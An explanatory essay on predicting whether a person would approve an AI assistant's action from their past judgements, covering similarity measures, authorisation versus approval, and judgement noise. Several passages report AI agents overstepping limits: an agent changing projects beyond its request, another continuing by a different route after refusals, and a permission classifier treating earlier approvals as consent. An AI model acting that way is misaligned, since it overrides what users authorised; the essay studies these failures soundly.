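# Predicting human approval in new situations from past judgements

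## What it means to predict approval from past judgements

Predicting approval from past judgements means using what a person or group decided about some situations to infer what they would decide about one they have not been asked about. The inference draws on a store of recorded judgements. Each one contains a case and what someone decided about it, such as a comment that a moderator removed or a file deletion that a user allowed. The situation not yet decided is called the new case, and a recorded judgement used to predict or decide it is called a precedent.

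Lawyers and moral philosophers reasoned from past judgements long before software existed. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to common law, where rulings in individual cases guide later ones, and to casuistry, in which theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries analysed the circumstances of a case instead of strictly applying a general theory. The paper proposes that AI systems draw on decided cases as well as written principles, because broad principles leave many everyday questions unsettled.

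Predicting approval from past judgements is an argument from analogy. In such an argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the ways in which two things are already known to be alike are reasons to believe that they are alike in another respect too. These reasons vary in strength and usually don't make the conclusion certain. Here the other respect is the decision. The argument is that because two cases are alike in certain respects, the same person would probably decide them the same way.

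In an invented example, Mara runs a small business and uses an AI assistant to handle her mail and files. The assistant has five recorded judgements and now faces a sixth case.

| Record (invented) | Action | How the parts bear on one another | Mara's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delete 40 old newsletters from the inbox | Nobody relies on the newsletters | Approved |
| B | Delete duplicate photos from the shared drive | The originals stay on the drive | Approved |
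| C | Throw out an old signed lease | It is the only copy, and her business partner relies on it | Refused |
| D | Send a meeting agenda to a client | The client is coming to the meeting | Approved |
| E | Send the salary sheet to a contractor | The contractor would learn what other people earn | Refused |
| New case | Delete 40 old invoices from the inbox | They are the only copies, and the accountant relies on them | None yet |

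Record A points towards yes and record C towards no. Before the assistant can choose between them, it needs a definite question to answer.

### Four different things to predict

"Would Mara be happy with this?" combines several questions that can have different answers. One is what Mara would do herself. On a busy evening she might delete the invoices to clear her inbox without thinking of the accountant, and an accurate forecast of her behaviour would include that mistake. Even careful behaviour is a poor guide to what a person will let someone else do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with AI agents (programs that choose and carry out the steps of a task) and surveyed 115. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks it for a reason and, even if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally.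 A system that correctly predicted that this person would delete the file would be wrong to infer that the agent may delete it.

Approval is a person's judgement that an action is acceptable, and it can come before, during or after the action. Approval beforehand is the answer Mara would give if the assistant asked her before acting. Her answer depends heavily on the information in the request. She might quickly agree to "Delete 40 old invoices?" but firmly refuse if the same request mentioned the accountant. People sometimes answer on partial information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 respondents who took the permission questions said they skim requests, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. A prediction of approval beforehand therefore has to specify how much the person knows when she answers.

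Endorsement afterwards is the judgement Mara would make on reflection, knowing the consequences. If she says yes to the short question, she may well regret it when the accountant asks for the invoices. Immediate and later judgements can also differ in the training of language models. Developers commonly train these models on people's ratings of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback in simulated hindsight. Immediate feedback produced higher immediate satisfaction, but hindsight feedback produced higher ratings in hindsight, higher true utility and less regret. A system that predicts first reactions very accurately can therefore still serve people worse than one that aims at their later verdict.

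Authorisation is permission that someone has given. Unlike the rest, it depends on what Mara has said rather than what she would say. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies this distinction to a programming assistant. The user must have authorised an action, and it is not enough that the action relates to the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a code project) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

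An assistant can have authorisation for an action without the user's approval, or the reverse. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to an entire workspace while asking it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. It had permission to make those changes, but the user didn't want them. Mara, by contrast, would almost certainly approve of deleting a forty-first newsletter, but she has not authorised it. Even an accurate prediction that she would approve does not give the assistant permission. She can give it permission by telling it to clear out newsletters whenever it likes, though it may still have to infer what she meant the instruction to cover.

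A prediction of what a group or institution will approve also needs to specify a date, because its standards can change. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 public posts from the RedNotes platform, which 20 expert moderators labelled for how far each post stirred up hostility between men and women. A revision of the moderation policy then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A reader cannot tell from a post alone which version of the policy applies to it.

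### Surface and relational similarity

Mara's new case resembles record A in one way and record C in another. Two cases are similar on the surface when they share wording, category labels or the objects involved. Mara's new action, "Delete 40 old invoices from the inbox", shares six of its seven words with the action in record A. It shares only the word "old" with record C's "throw out an old signed lease", and one action concerns e-mail while the other concerns paper.

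Two cases have relational similarity when their parts are related in similar ways, such as who relies on what or what causes what. In record C, throwing out the lease would destroy the only copy, which a business partner relies on. Deleting the invoices would likewise deprive the accountant of something they rely on. Record A has no counterpart to the accountant, because nobody relies on the newsletters.

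Both terms have close precursors in cognitive science. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes a scheme from structure-mapping theory, the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 account of how people align the relations in two situations. Under this scheme, two systems have literal similarity if they share both attributes and relations, are a mere-appearance match if they share attributes but few relations, and form an analogy if they share relations but few attributes. The invoices and the newsletters are close to a mere-appearance match, while the invoices and the lease form an analogy. Petersen and colleagues add that these categories have gradual boundaries and that the classification depends on the context of the comparison.

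Surface similarity provides some evidence of approval. If tomorrow's request is to delete 40 more newsletters, record A matches it in both wording and relations, so a simple comparison of wording gives the right answer. Most requests to an assistant like Mara's are probably this routine, but the assistant can't identify the exceptions from wording alone.

### The steps of the inference

The inference has five steps: describe the new case, find precedents, match them to it, transfer the decision, and check whether the transfer holds. These steps overlap with the processes Petersen and colleagues list for analogical reasoning in general, including encoding (how memory represents a case), retrieval and mapping. They warn that these processes depend on one another and can happen at the same time, so the order given here is for convenience.

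Description comes first because the later steps can't use anything it leaves out. If the assistant had logged only the actions in Mara's table, no comparison could have recovered the detail about the accountant. Lu and colleagues measured how much this step can matter, using 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. They varied the description but kept the same encoder, a program that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how close two texts are. The system caught 64.6% of the unsafe posts when given the original text, 72.5% when given a language model's summary, and 85.2% when given a structured description that kept the suspicious phrases word for word alongside the post's topic, core claim and type of expression.

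Deciding which features belong in the description takes knowledge of the domain. Feng and colleagues held six workshops with 20 legal experts to find out what they consider when judging whether an AI system's answer to a legal question is appropriate. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any users were minors, what kind of data the company collected, and whether its advertisers collected data too. The owner had not mentioned these details about users or advertisers.

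The best precedent can be hard to find when it shares few words with the new case. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people often failed to recall an analogous case that was demonstrably in their memory, and in which recall tended to follow surface features. It notes that other researchers later disputed these generalisations. Software commonly searches by textual similarity. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), for example, ranks past decisions by the similarity of their encoded messages and takes the nearest five. Mara's assistant has only five records, so it can read them all. If it had five thousand, a similarity search could return only newsletter deletions and miss the lease.

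Matching two cases means building a mapping, which assigns the elements of one case to the elements of the other and preserves their relations. The new case maps easily onto record C, with the invoices corresponding to the lease, deleting to throwing out, and the accountant to the business partner. In record A, the invoices correspond to the newsletters and the inbox to the inbox, but the accountant has no counterpart. Existing systems do not always specify what kind of match they require. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) gives a language model past comments that a moderator removed or kept and has it pick out the decisions relevant to a new comment. The instructions define a relevant decision as one where the new comment shows "some similarities" to the past one. By that standard, both the newsletters and the lease are relevant to Mara's invoices, even though they support opposite predictions.

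Transfer means using the mapping to apply the past decision to the new situation. Mara refused to throw out the lease, so the assistant predicts that she would refuse to delete the invoices.

The last step tests that prediction against what the mapping left out. Suppose the accountant has closed the books for those years and no longer needs the invoices. Then the two cases no longer share the relation that supported a refusal. Or suppose Mara kept the lease because it was a signed legal document, not because of her partner. Her record gives the decision but not the reason, so the assistant has to guess it. The case library that Lu and colleagues designed does store a rationale with each decision, but the system uses it only for later audits and predicts from the labels alone. As a safeguard, the system sends the post to a human reviewer when no retrieved precedent is close enough to count.

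### Where such inference is in use

Social scientists use language models to stand in for survey respondents. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes extensive use of these "silicon samples" in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing. Some simulations start from demographic details, others from an interview with the real person. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), interview-based agents matched participants' answers on a large American survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they answered again. This work mostly predicts people's answers one question at a time. Agents can do that well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample, according to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026).

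Developers train chatbots using reward models, which they train to score outputs as people would. Training fits a reward model's parameters to past human judgements, so the model does not look up those judgements when it scores a new output.

In content moderation, past decisions stay visible as precedents. Lu and colleagues tested a system that compares each new post with a library of 40,000 already decided posts and labels it by a vote among the closest matches. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the models. *Case Law Grounding* also applies the idea to individuals, using a user's own past toxicity ratings as precedents to predict what that user would find toxic in a feed.

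Assistants that decide when to ask permission are the use closest to Mara's. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses a user's earlier decisions to predict whether they would let an agent have a piece of data. Each decision is recorded with the query, the type of data and the name of the tool that requested it. Anthropic introduced auto mode for its programming assistant, Claude Code, on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users had been accepting 93% of permission prompts, and auto mode leaves many of those approvals to a separate classifier. The classifier uses the user's messages, the agent's actions and written criteria, but has no library of precedents to search.

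The classifier still sometimes reasoned from precedent. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that in most cases it had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented. In some of these cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. An assistant would make the same mistake if it deleted Mara's invoices because she had once let it delete newsletters.

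## What a recorded approval tells, and how repeatable it is

A recorded approval measures one person's judgement at one moment, in answer to one form of question. In record A, Mara may have approved deleting the newsletters because nobody relies on them, because her inbox was full, or because she was on the phone and wanted the prompt to go away. These reasons leave the same entry but support different predictions about the invoices.

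### What the entry leaves out

The most serious omission from a recorded approval is the reason, because the reason determines how far the judgement extends to new situations. Researchers can collect reasons with little effort. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), participants decided which permissions various apps should have and picked a reason for their decisions from a list. With a similar list, the assistant would not have to guess why Mara kept the lease, though the list would limit the reasons she could give.

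The entry also doesn't show what else the person could have answered. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), participants in the user study behind Wu and colleagues' permission predictor could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". A log with only yes and no would merge the first two answers, although only the first gives permission for future requests.

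The scope of a refusal is just as unclear. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want permission tools to let users distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach. Approvals can also be narrower than their labels. According to *PrivacySIM*, people would share their location with one app but not another, so an entry reading "location: approved" is too broad.

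People sometimes approve requests without paying much attention to them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In an experiment on cookie banners in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants said they had read the request completely in 11.8% of cases and not at all in 40.0%. They misremembered their own choice in 15.3% of cases. People probably take more care over deleting files than over cookie banners, and 76.6% of Salerno's respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Approval to delete a file may therefore deserve more weight as a precedent than approval to read one.

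### How cases get into the record

A judgement is recorded only if someone asks for it, and this alone can make a minority view look like the majority's. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people set standing rules for a simulated assistant. For access to private information, 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". When the assistant later tried to read their bank transactions, only the 23 who had chosen "ask" saw a prompt, and 15 of them (65%) approved. Across the whole group, the assistant got access in 17 of 35 cases. A log of the prompts would show majority approval, although 18 of the 35 people had either refused the request or ruled it out in advance.

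Other records contain only contested cases. If Mara's assistant logged only the requests she hesitated over, refusals would be far more common in the log than in her work as a whole, and the assistant would overestimate how likely she was to refuse a routine request such as a newsletter.

A record of mostly routine cases biases predictions towards yes. An assistant may ask only about actions it already expects Mara to accept, or she may handle the delicate deletions herself. The log then contains almost nothing but approvals, and a program that always predicts "yes" scores nearly 100% on it. Testing on held-out entries wouldn't expose the problem, because they were selected in the same way. Automation can also leave a record out of date. Once the assistant stops asking about newsletters, it receives no new judgements about them, even if Mara starts reading one.

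In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. These ten preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. Those judgements are more repeatable, but the resulting accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

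### Collecting judgements deliberately

A designer who cannot trust the cases that happen to arrive can choose which cases to use. Feng and colleagues propose a way to build a case repository, a library of cases and judgements about them. They began with legal advice, using 33 seed cases, many of them from an online forum where people ask legal questions. They drew the key dimensions, meaning the features that affect how an AI system should respond, from workshops with lawyers.

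GPT-4, a language model, then wrote variations of a seed case along one dimension at a time. For the mobile game company that sells user data, it wrote three versions, in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it without sharing it, or shared it with the company. In the final stage, members of the public see a case with five styles of response, including a refusal, a general answer and a follow-up question. They rate how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same thing. They can also correct nonsensical details, and the corrected cases go back for judgement.

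Variations like these can partly make up for missing reasons. If two cases differ in one feature and the same person judges them differently, that feature probably mattered to her. Mara's assistant could ask about the invoices as they are, then with copies on the shared drive, then with the accountant's work finished, and it would learn more from those three answers than from another forty about newsletters.

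A drawback of the procedure is that people judge invented situations with nothing at stake. Feng and colleagues also note that ambiguous cases, or cases people don't care much about, may make weak precedents. Removing them from the library would make judgements look more settled than they are. Asking some questions twice would at least measure the uncertainty. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), every participant judges the same 20 of 1,800 scenarios a second time, and the researchers give more weight to people who answer consistently. This reduces noise but gives less weight to anyone who finds the questions hard.

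### The ceiling that inconsistency sets

If a person sometimes answers the same question differently, a predictor based only on the question cannot be expected to be right every time. Suppose she approves case i with probability pᵢ because her mood and attention vary. Even given pᵢ, the predictor does best by choosing the likelier answer, which is correct with probability max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). The mean of this quantity over all cases is the highest accuracy the predictor can be expected to reach.

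Retest agreement differs from the ceiling. Two sittings agree on case i if she says yes both times or no both times, which has probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². If every pᵢ is 0.9, the ceiling is 90%, but the sittings agree in only 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases.

The same 82% could come from a person with a lower ceiling. If she has settled views on 64% of cases and tosses a coin on the other 36%, her answers in the two sittings match on all of the settled cases and half of the rest, or 82%, and the best predictor is also right 82% of the time. If agreement is A, the ceiling lies between A, when each case is either settled or a coin toss, and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, when every case is equally uncertain.

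Treating the agreement rate between two people as the limit on a model's accuracy can understate how much the model could improve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 comparisons, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. If the experts' answers behave like independent draws from one pool of opinion, the formula puts the limit for predicting a single expert between 71% and 83%. The paper's model reached 65.7%, so it may have up to 17 points left to gain instead of 6.

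Several studies have asked the same people to judge the same cases more than once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six dilemmas in which killing one person saves five, then judge them again 6 to 8 days later. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs up to 20 times over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people. Both kidney studies report how often a person gave their most common answer, which estimates max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) directly.

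| Source | Judgement | Measured consistency | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Moral dilemmas, two sittings | 86% did not cross the midpoint | 86–92% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot answers, two sittings | 68% preferred the same answer | 68–80% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Contested kidney cases | Usual answer 86–88% of the time | 86–88% |
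| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Near-unanimous kidney cases | Usual answer at least 99% of the time | At least 99% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney cases of varying difficulty | Usual answer 80–94% of the time | 80–94% |

These ceilings are approximate. The formula assumes two possible answers, but another 11% of the ratings in the dilemma study moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. It also assumes the sittings are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which is why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names and the kidney researchers shuffled the order of patients and features. The 68% for chatbot answers rests on only 75 comparisons. The kidney figures run slightly high because they measure how often people gave their most common answer, and even random answers usually favour one option. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would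 appear about 59% consistent over 20 showings and 66% over six.

A predictor could also beat the ceiling if it had information missing from the case description, such as that Mara is in a hurry. The ceiling depends on the mix of cases. The gap between 86% and 99% in the table comes entirely from which kidney cases people judged, so we can't infer much about newsletters from the figure for hard dilemmas.

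None of these experiments repeated a permission request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* provides the nearest evidence. It found that individuals' decisions within one domain were often consistent, although those of some privacy-conscious participants varied widely. Those decisions concerned different requests, so they don't show how often people would make the same decision if a request were repeated.

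### Noise and changes of mind

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency in the kidney studies. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one contested pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 for usual ones. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. The researchers also estimated the weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, then used the weights to score both patients. On contested pairs, people were less consistent when the two scores were closer. Haste may matter more when someone is dismissing her fiftieth permission prompt.

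A person may have no settled view to predict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much an annotator's ratings vary within one type of harmful content, relative to how much they vary overall. The paper treats high values as a possible sign that the annotator is answering without a real opinion (a "non-attitude") or constructing a preference on the spot. Poor measurement can also produce high values.

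The formula also treats pᵢ as fixed, but a person can change her mind. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. The models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12). For the 153 participants whose answers and models were both unstable, a model trained on one session made more errors as time passed. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

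Whether a system should follow such changes depends on their cause. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasoning as well.

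A third sitting can partly test whether a changed judgement reflects a real change of mind, because a real change should last. A summary of the dilemma study, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that changes between the first two sittings mostly did not persist at the third, and that measures of reflective thinking did not predict who would change. Most of the changes over a couple of weeks therefore look like noise. Over years, a larger share could be real, so a record should at least date its entries.

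### Standing rules and momentary approvals

The people who set rules about their bank transactions were one group in a larger experiment. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the request, such as buying $12 travel insurance or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only the ten actions that a model passed to them, including all seven extras. The third set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

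Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules postponed the decision to a runtime prompt, where a hurried click could still settle it. The assistant carried out 148 out-of-request actions in this group. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked a share of these actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided everything case by case. The share was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

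Participants in the rule group approved 66.8% of the out-of-request actions they saw, against 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Selection could explain some of this gap, because people who had ruled an action out never saw the prompt for it. But even if every action without a prompt counts as a refusal, the rule group still approved 133 of 245, or 54%. The number of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since the rule group saw fewer, and we can't determine the cause from Yan's data.

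Before the simulated day, all participants had also answered eight short vignettes about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about first, or never do. In the rule group, 56 of the later out-of-request prompts matched a vignette to which the person had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these 56 prompts, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. An assistant that used the vignette answers as precedents would have predicted these 24 approvals wrongly, while one that used the approvals would override what the same people had said they wanted minutes earlier.

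The two questions were worded differently, however. In the earlier vignette, the assistant looks through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The later runtime prompt was only "Read your recent bank transactions", so people had to notice for themselves that the assistant was exceeding its task. Some of the reversals may therefore be due to the change in description, as with the two versions of Mara's invoice request.

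The runtime answer is arguably a better precedent than the vignette answer, because by then the person knows the price, the recipient and what the assistant is working on, whereas a vignette covers a whole class of actions. Someone can reasonably reject unrequested purchases in general and still want $12 of travel insurance. Yan acknowledges that people may have reversed their answers because they reconsidered the specific case, and notes that these approvals broke no rule, because "ask" had left the decision open.

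Salerno and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, and that a system should not take them alone to mean that the person wants the same decision in future. Yan's participants also had no real money or messages at risk, so they had little to lose by approving. Both readings are probably right about different actions. All 31 people in the rule group who saw a prompt to call the airport approved it, and I doubt many would regret that. Regret seems more likely among the 17 out of 23 who let the assistant read their private messages. Asking people afterwards whether they endorse an action would separate the approvals they stand by from those they regret. Yan's final screen asked participants whether each action that ran was fine with them, not what they wanted, or something they were unsure about, and a permission log could store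 the same answer.

If Mara clicks yes to "Delete 40 old invoices?" on a busy evening, she has authorised that deletion. Her click is also evidence that she would accept a similar deletion, described the same way and in the same conditions. It doesn't show that she is generally willing to lose records her accountant needs. Yan suggests that an assistant that notices a user always approves messages to one recipient could propose a rule for that recipient alone and wait for the user to confirm it.

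## Predicting by similarity: nearest cases and weighted votes

The simplest way to predict from a log of approvals is to find the recorded cases most like the new one and go with the most common decision among them. Statisticians call this the k-nearest-neighbour method, where k is the number of cases consulted. It needs a measure of how alike two cases are, but no theory of why Mara decided as she did.

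### From texts to votes

Software usually gets that measure from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Training places the vectors of texts with similar meanings close together, so "delete old invoices" should be closer to "remove past bills" than to "book a flight". A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

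The assistant embeds every recorded case once and stores the vectors. When a new case arrives, the assistant embeds it, ranks the recorded cases by similarity to it, keeps the top k and counts their decisions. Older search methods compare the words that two texts share and give rare words more weight, so they can fail to match "invoice" with "bill". *LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval* (Premasiri, Ranasinghe and Mitkov, 2025) reports that most methods for finding prior court cases still rely on traditional techniques.

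The choice of k matters a lot when there are few records. Suppose that, judged by wording, record A scores 0.9 for similarity to the invoice request, record B scores 0.6, and the other three score 0.2 each. With k = 1, only the newsletters count, and the prediction is approval. With k = 3, the newsletters and the duplicate photos already form a majority for approval. With k = 5, approval wins by three to two whatever the similarities are, because a k that is large relative to the number of records just gives Mara's most common answer.

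### Weighting the votes

A refinement is to let every record vote but give closer ones more weight. Write yᵢ = 1 if Mara approved case i and yᵢ = 0 if she refused it, and let s(x, xᵢ) be the similarity between the new case x and the recorded case xᵢ. Then

predicted approval = Σ s(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ s(x, xᵢ).

The table applies this formula to Mara's records with two sets of invented weights, one based on the wording of the requests and the other on who relies on what. The second set therefore gives the lease the highest weight, and gives the salary sheet slightly more than the newsletters because other people would again lose something.

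| Record | Decision | Surface weight | Relational weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: newsletters | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: duplicate photos | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C: signed lease | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D: meeting agenda | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| E: salary sheet | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total weight | | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Weight of approved records | | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| **Predicted approval** | | **0.81** | **0.29** |

Both columns use the same records and formula, so the prediction changes from probable approval to probable refusal only because the similarity measure is different.

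*Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) places the formula between two extremes. If every case gets the same weight, the formula gives the plain average of past decisions, which is 0.6 for Mara. If only identical cases get any weight, it gives the average over exact repeats, and Mara has none. Weights between these extremes draw on more cases than exact repeats alone, but some of those cases are less relevant.

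They also prove that anyone whose rankings of possible predictions satisfy four conditions must be ranking them by closeness to this weighted average, for some similarity function. The most important condition is the combination axiom, which requires that if one prediction is more likely than another given each of two databases, it is also more likely given the two combined.

This is reasonable when evidence accumulates case by case, but it fails when a pattern is visible only across the cases together. In their example, the past observations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (5, 5), and the task is to predict the value at 6. Most people would say 6, but a weighted average of the numbers 1 to 5 can't exceed 5. The same can happen with approvals. Suppose Mara approved all ten purchases at $5, eight out of ten at $50 and five out of ten at $100. She looks likely to refuse a $500 purchase,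 yet if purchases at the same price carry equal weight, the formula can't put her chance of approving it below 50%.

Dividing by the total weight also hides how close the records are. If every surface weight in the table were a tenth as large, all five records would be poor matches, but the prediction would still be 0.81. If Mara had approved all five requests, the formula would give 1.00 for any new action. A system that uses this formula therefore needs a separate check on whether the records are close enough to support a prediction.

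Unlike the average, a related formula reflects how thin the evidence is. *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995) proposes that people choose between acts by their results in similar past cases. The value of an act is the sum of the utilities it produced before (how good each result was), each multiplied by the similarity of that case to the present one. In Mara's case, an approved proposal counts as +1 and a refused one as −1. The assistant has proposed to get rid of something three times, in records A, B and C. With surface weights, the value of proposing it again is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.3. With relational weights, it is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5. An act with no history has a value of 0, so with relational weights the assistant would propose something untried instead, such as moving the invoices to an archive. If the surface weights were a tenth as large, the value would fall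 from 1.3 to 0.13, whereas the average stayed at 0.81.

Some evidence suggests that people's own choices fit this theory. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2016) applied it to earlier experiments with a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The theory could explain how overall cooperation changed over time, and fitted those changes better than an existing model. Because these results are about overall cooperation, they don't show how well the theory would predict one person's next choice.

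### Estimating similarity from the record

Since the weights can reverse the prediction, a designer needs some basis for choosing them. Gilboa and colleagues suggest estimating the similarity function from past decisions. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2011), in *A similarity-based approach to prediction*, use the form

s(x, x′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where xⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ is how much a difference in that feature matters. If wⱼ = 0, the formula ignores the feature. To estimate the weights, the software hides each past decision in turn, predicts it from the others, and picks the wⱼ that make the total error smallest. When the order of the cases matters, it uses only earlier cases to predict later ones.

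Mara's five records are enough to try this by hand, predicting each one from the others. Suppose the assistant treats two cases as similar only if both involve getting rid of something or both involve sending something. It then gets the lease wrong, because Mara approved both of the other disposals. It also gets the agenda and the salary sheet wrong, because each is predicted from the other, and the newsletters and photos end in ties. Now suppose the assistant treats cases as similar if they agree on whether someone other than Mara would lose something. The three approvals predict one another, the two refusals predict each other, and all five predictions are right. This measure groups the invoices with the refusals, so the assistant would predict that Mara would refuse.

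With only five records, many other features would also look predictive. Of the 32 ways to assign a yes-or-no feature to five cases, two separate Mara's approvals perfectly from her refusals. A feature filled in by coin tosses would therefore do so one time in 16, and a description with 100 irrelevant features would contain about six that look as good as the right one. More records make the estimates more trustworthy. *A similarity-based approach to prediction* also treats the weights as testable, so rejecting wⱼ = 0 is evidence that feature j matters to the judgement. *Asymptotic theory for empirical similarity models* proves that the estimated parameters approach the true ones as cases accumulate, provided that new values really arise from similarity-weighted averages of old ones.

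More entries don't help if they repeat the same case. Gilboa and colleagues point out that if a database contains exact copies of its records, the best-fitting similarity function ignores everything except identical cases. A log full of near-identical newsletter approvals would push the estimated function in that direction, making it useless for predicting whether someone would approve an invoice.

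The overall size of the weights matters too, because it sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose Mara's log held 50 newsletter approvals instead of one, each with a low relational similarity of 0.2. Together they would outweigh the lease, and predicted approval would rise from 0.29 to 0.90. Tripling every wⱼ cubes every similarity, so each newsletter's similarity would drop to 0.008 and the lease's only to 0.73, giving a prediction of 0.35. Statisticians call this choice the bandwidth of a kernel estimator, a standard tool for fitting curves of unknown shape. Gilboa and colleagues show that their formula has the same mathematical form as this estimator.

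A person may also follow a rule that no weighting of cases expresses well. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, describe a decision maker who weighs both similar past cases and general theories of how the data arise. One such theory might be that Mara refuses whenever someone relies on the only copy.

### The smoothness condition

Neighbouring cases are a good guide if judgements change little over small distances. Let p(x) be the probability that Mara would approve case x, and let d be the distance between two cases. The condition is that

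|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for some reasonably small number L. If every neighbour lies within distance r of the new case, each one's approval probability is within Lr of the new case's, and so is any weighted average of them. *Empirical Similarity* states the requirement informally: the formula should predict reasonably well if the underlying relationship is smooth enough and many observations are evenly scattered.

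Noise in the judgements adds to the error. If k neighbours have equal weight and their judgements vary independently, the share of approvals among them has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), which is 0.5 for one neighbour and 0.13 for fifteen. Using more neighbours reduces this noise, but the extra ones are further away, so Lr grows.

Even a past case that matches the new one exactly can give a wrong prediction, because the original judgement was noisy. If Mara approves a certain request 90% of the time, copying one of her past answers predicts her next answer correctly 82% of the time, which is how often two of her answers agree. Using the majority of three past answers raises the accuracy to 88%, close to the maximum possible of 90%.

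Whether p is smooth depends on both Mara's judgements and how the system measures distance. Changing "newsletters" to "invoices" alters one word in her request and probably turns her approval into a refusal. If the system measures distance by wording, p drops sharply over a small distance and no reasonable L exists. A measure based on who relies on what would place the two requests far apart, making the drop more gradual.

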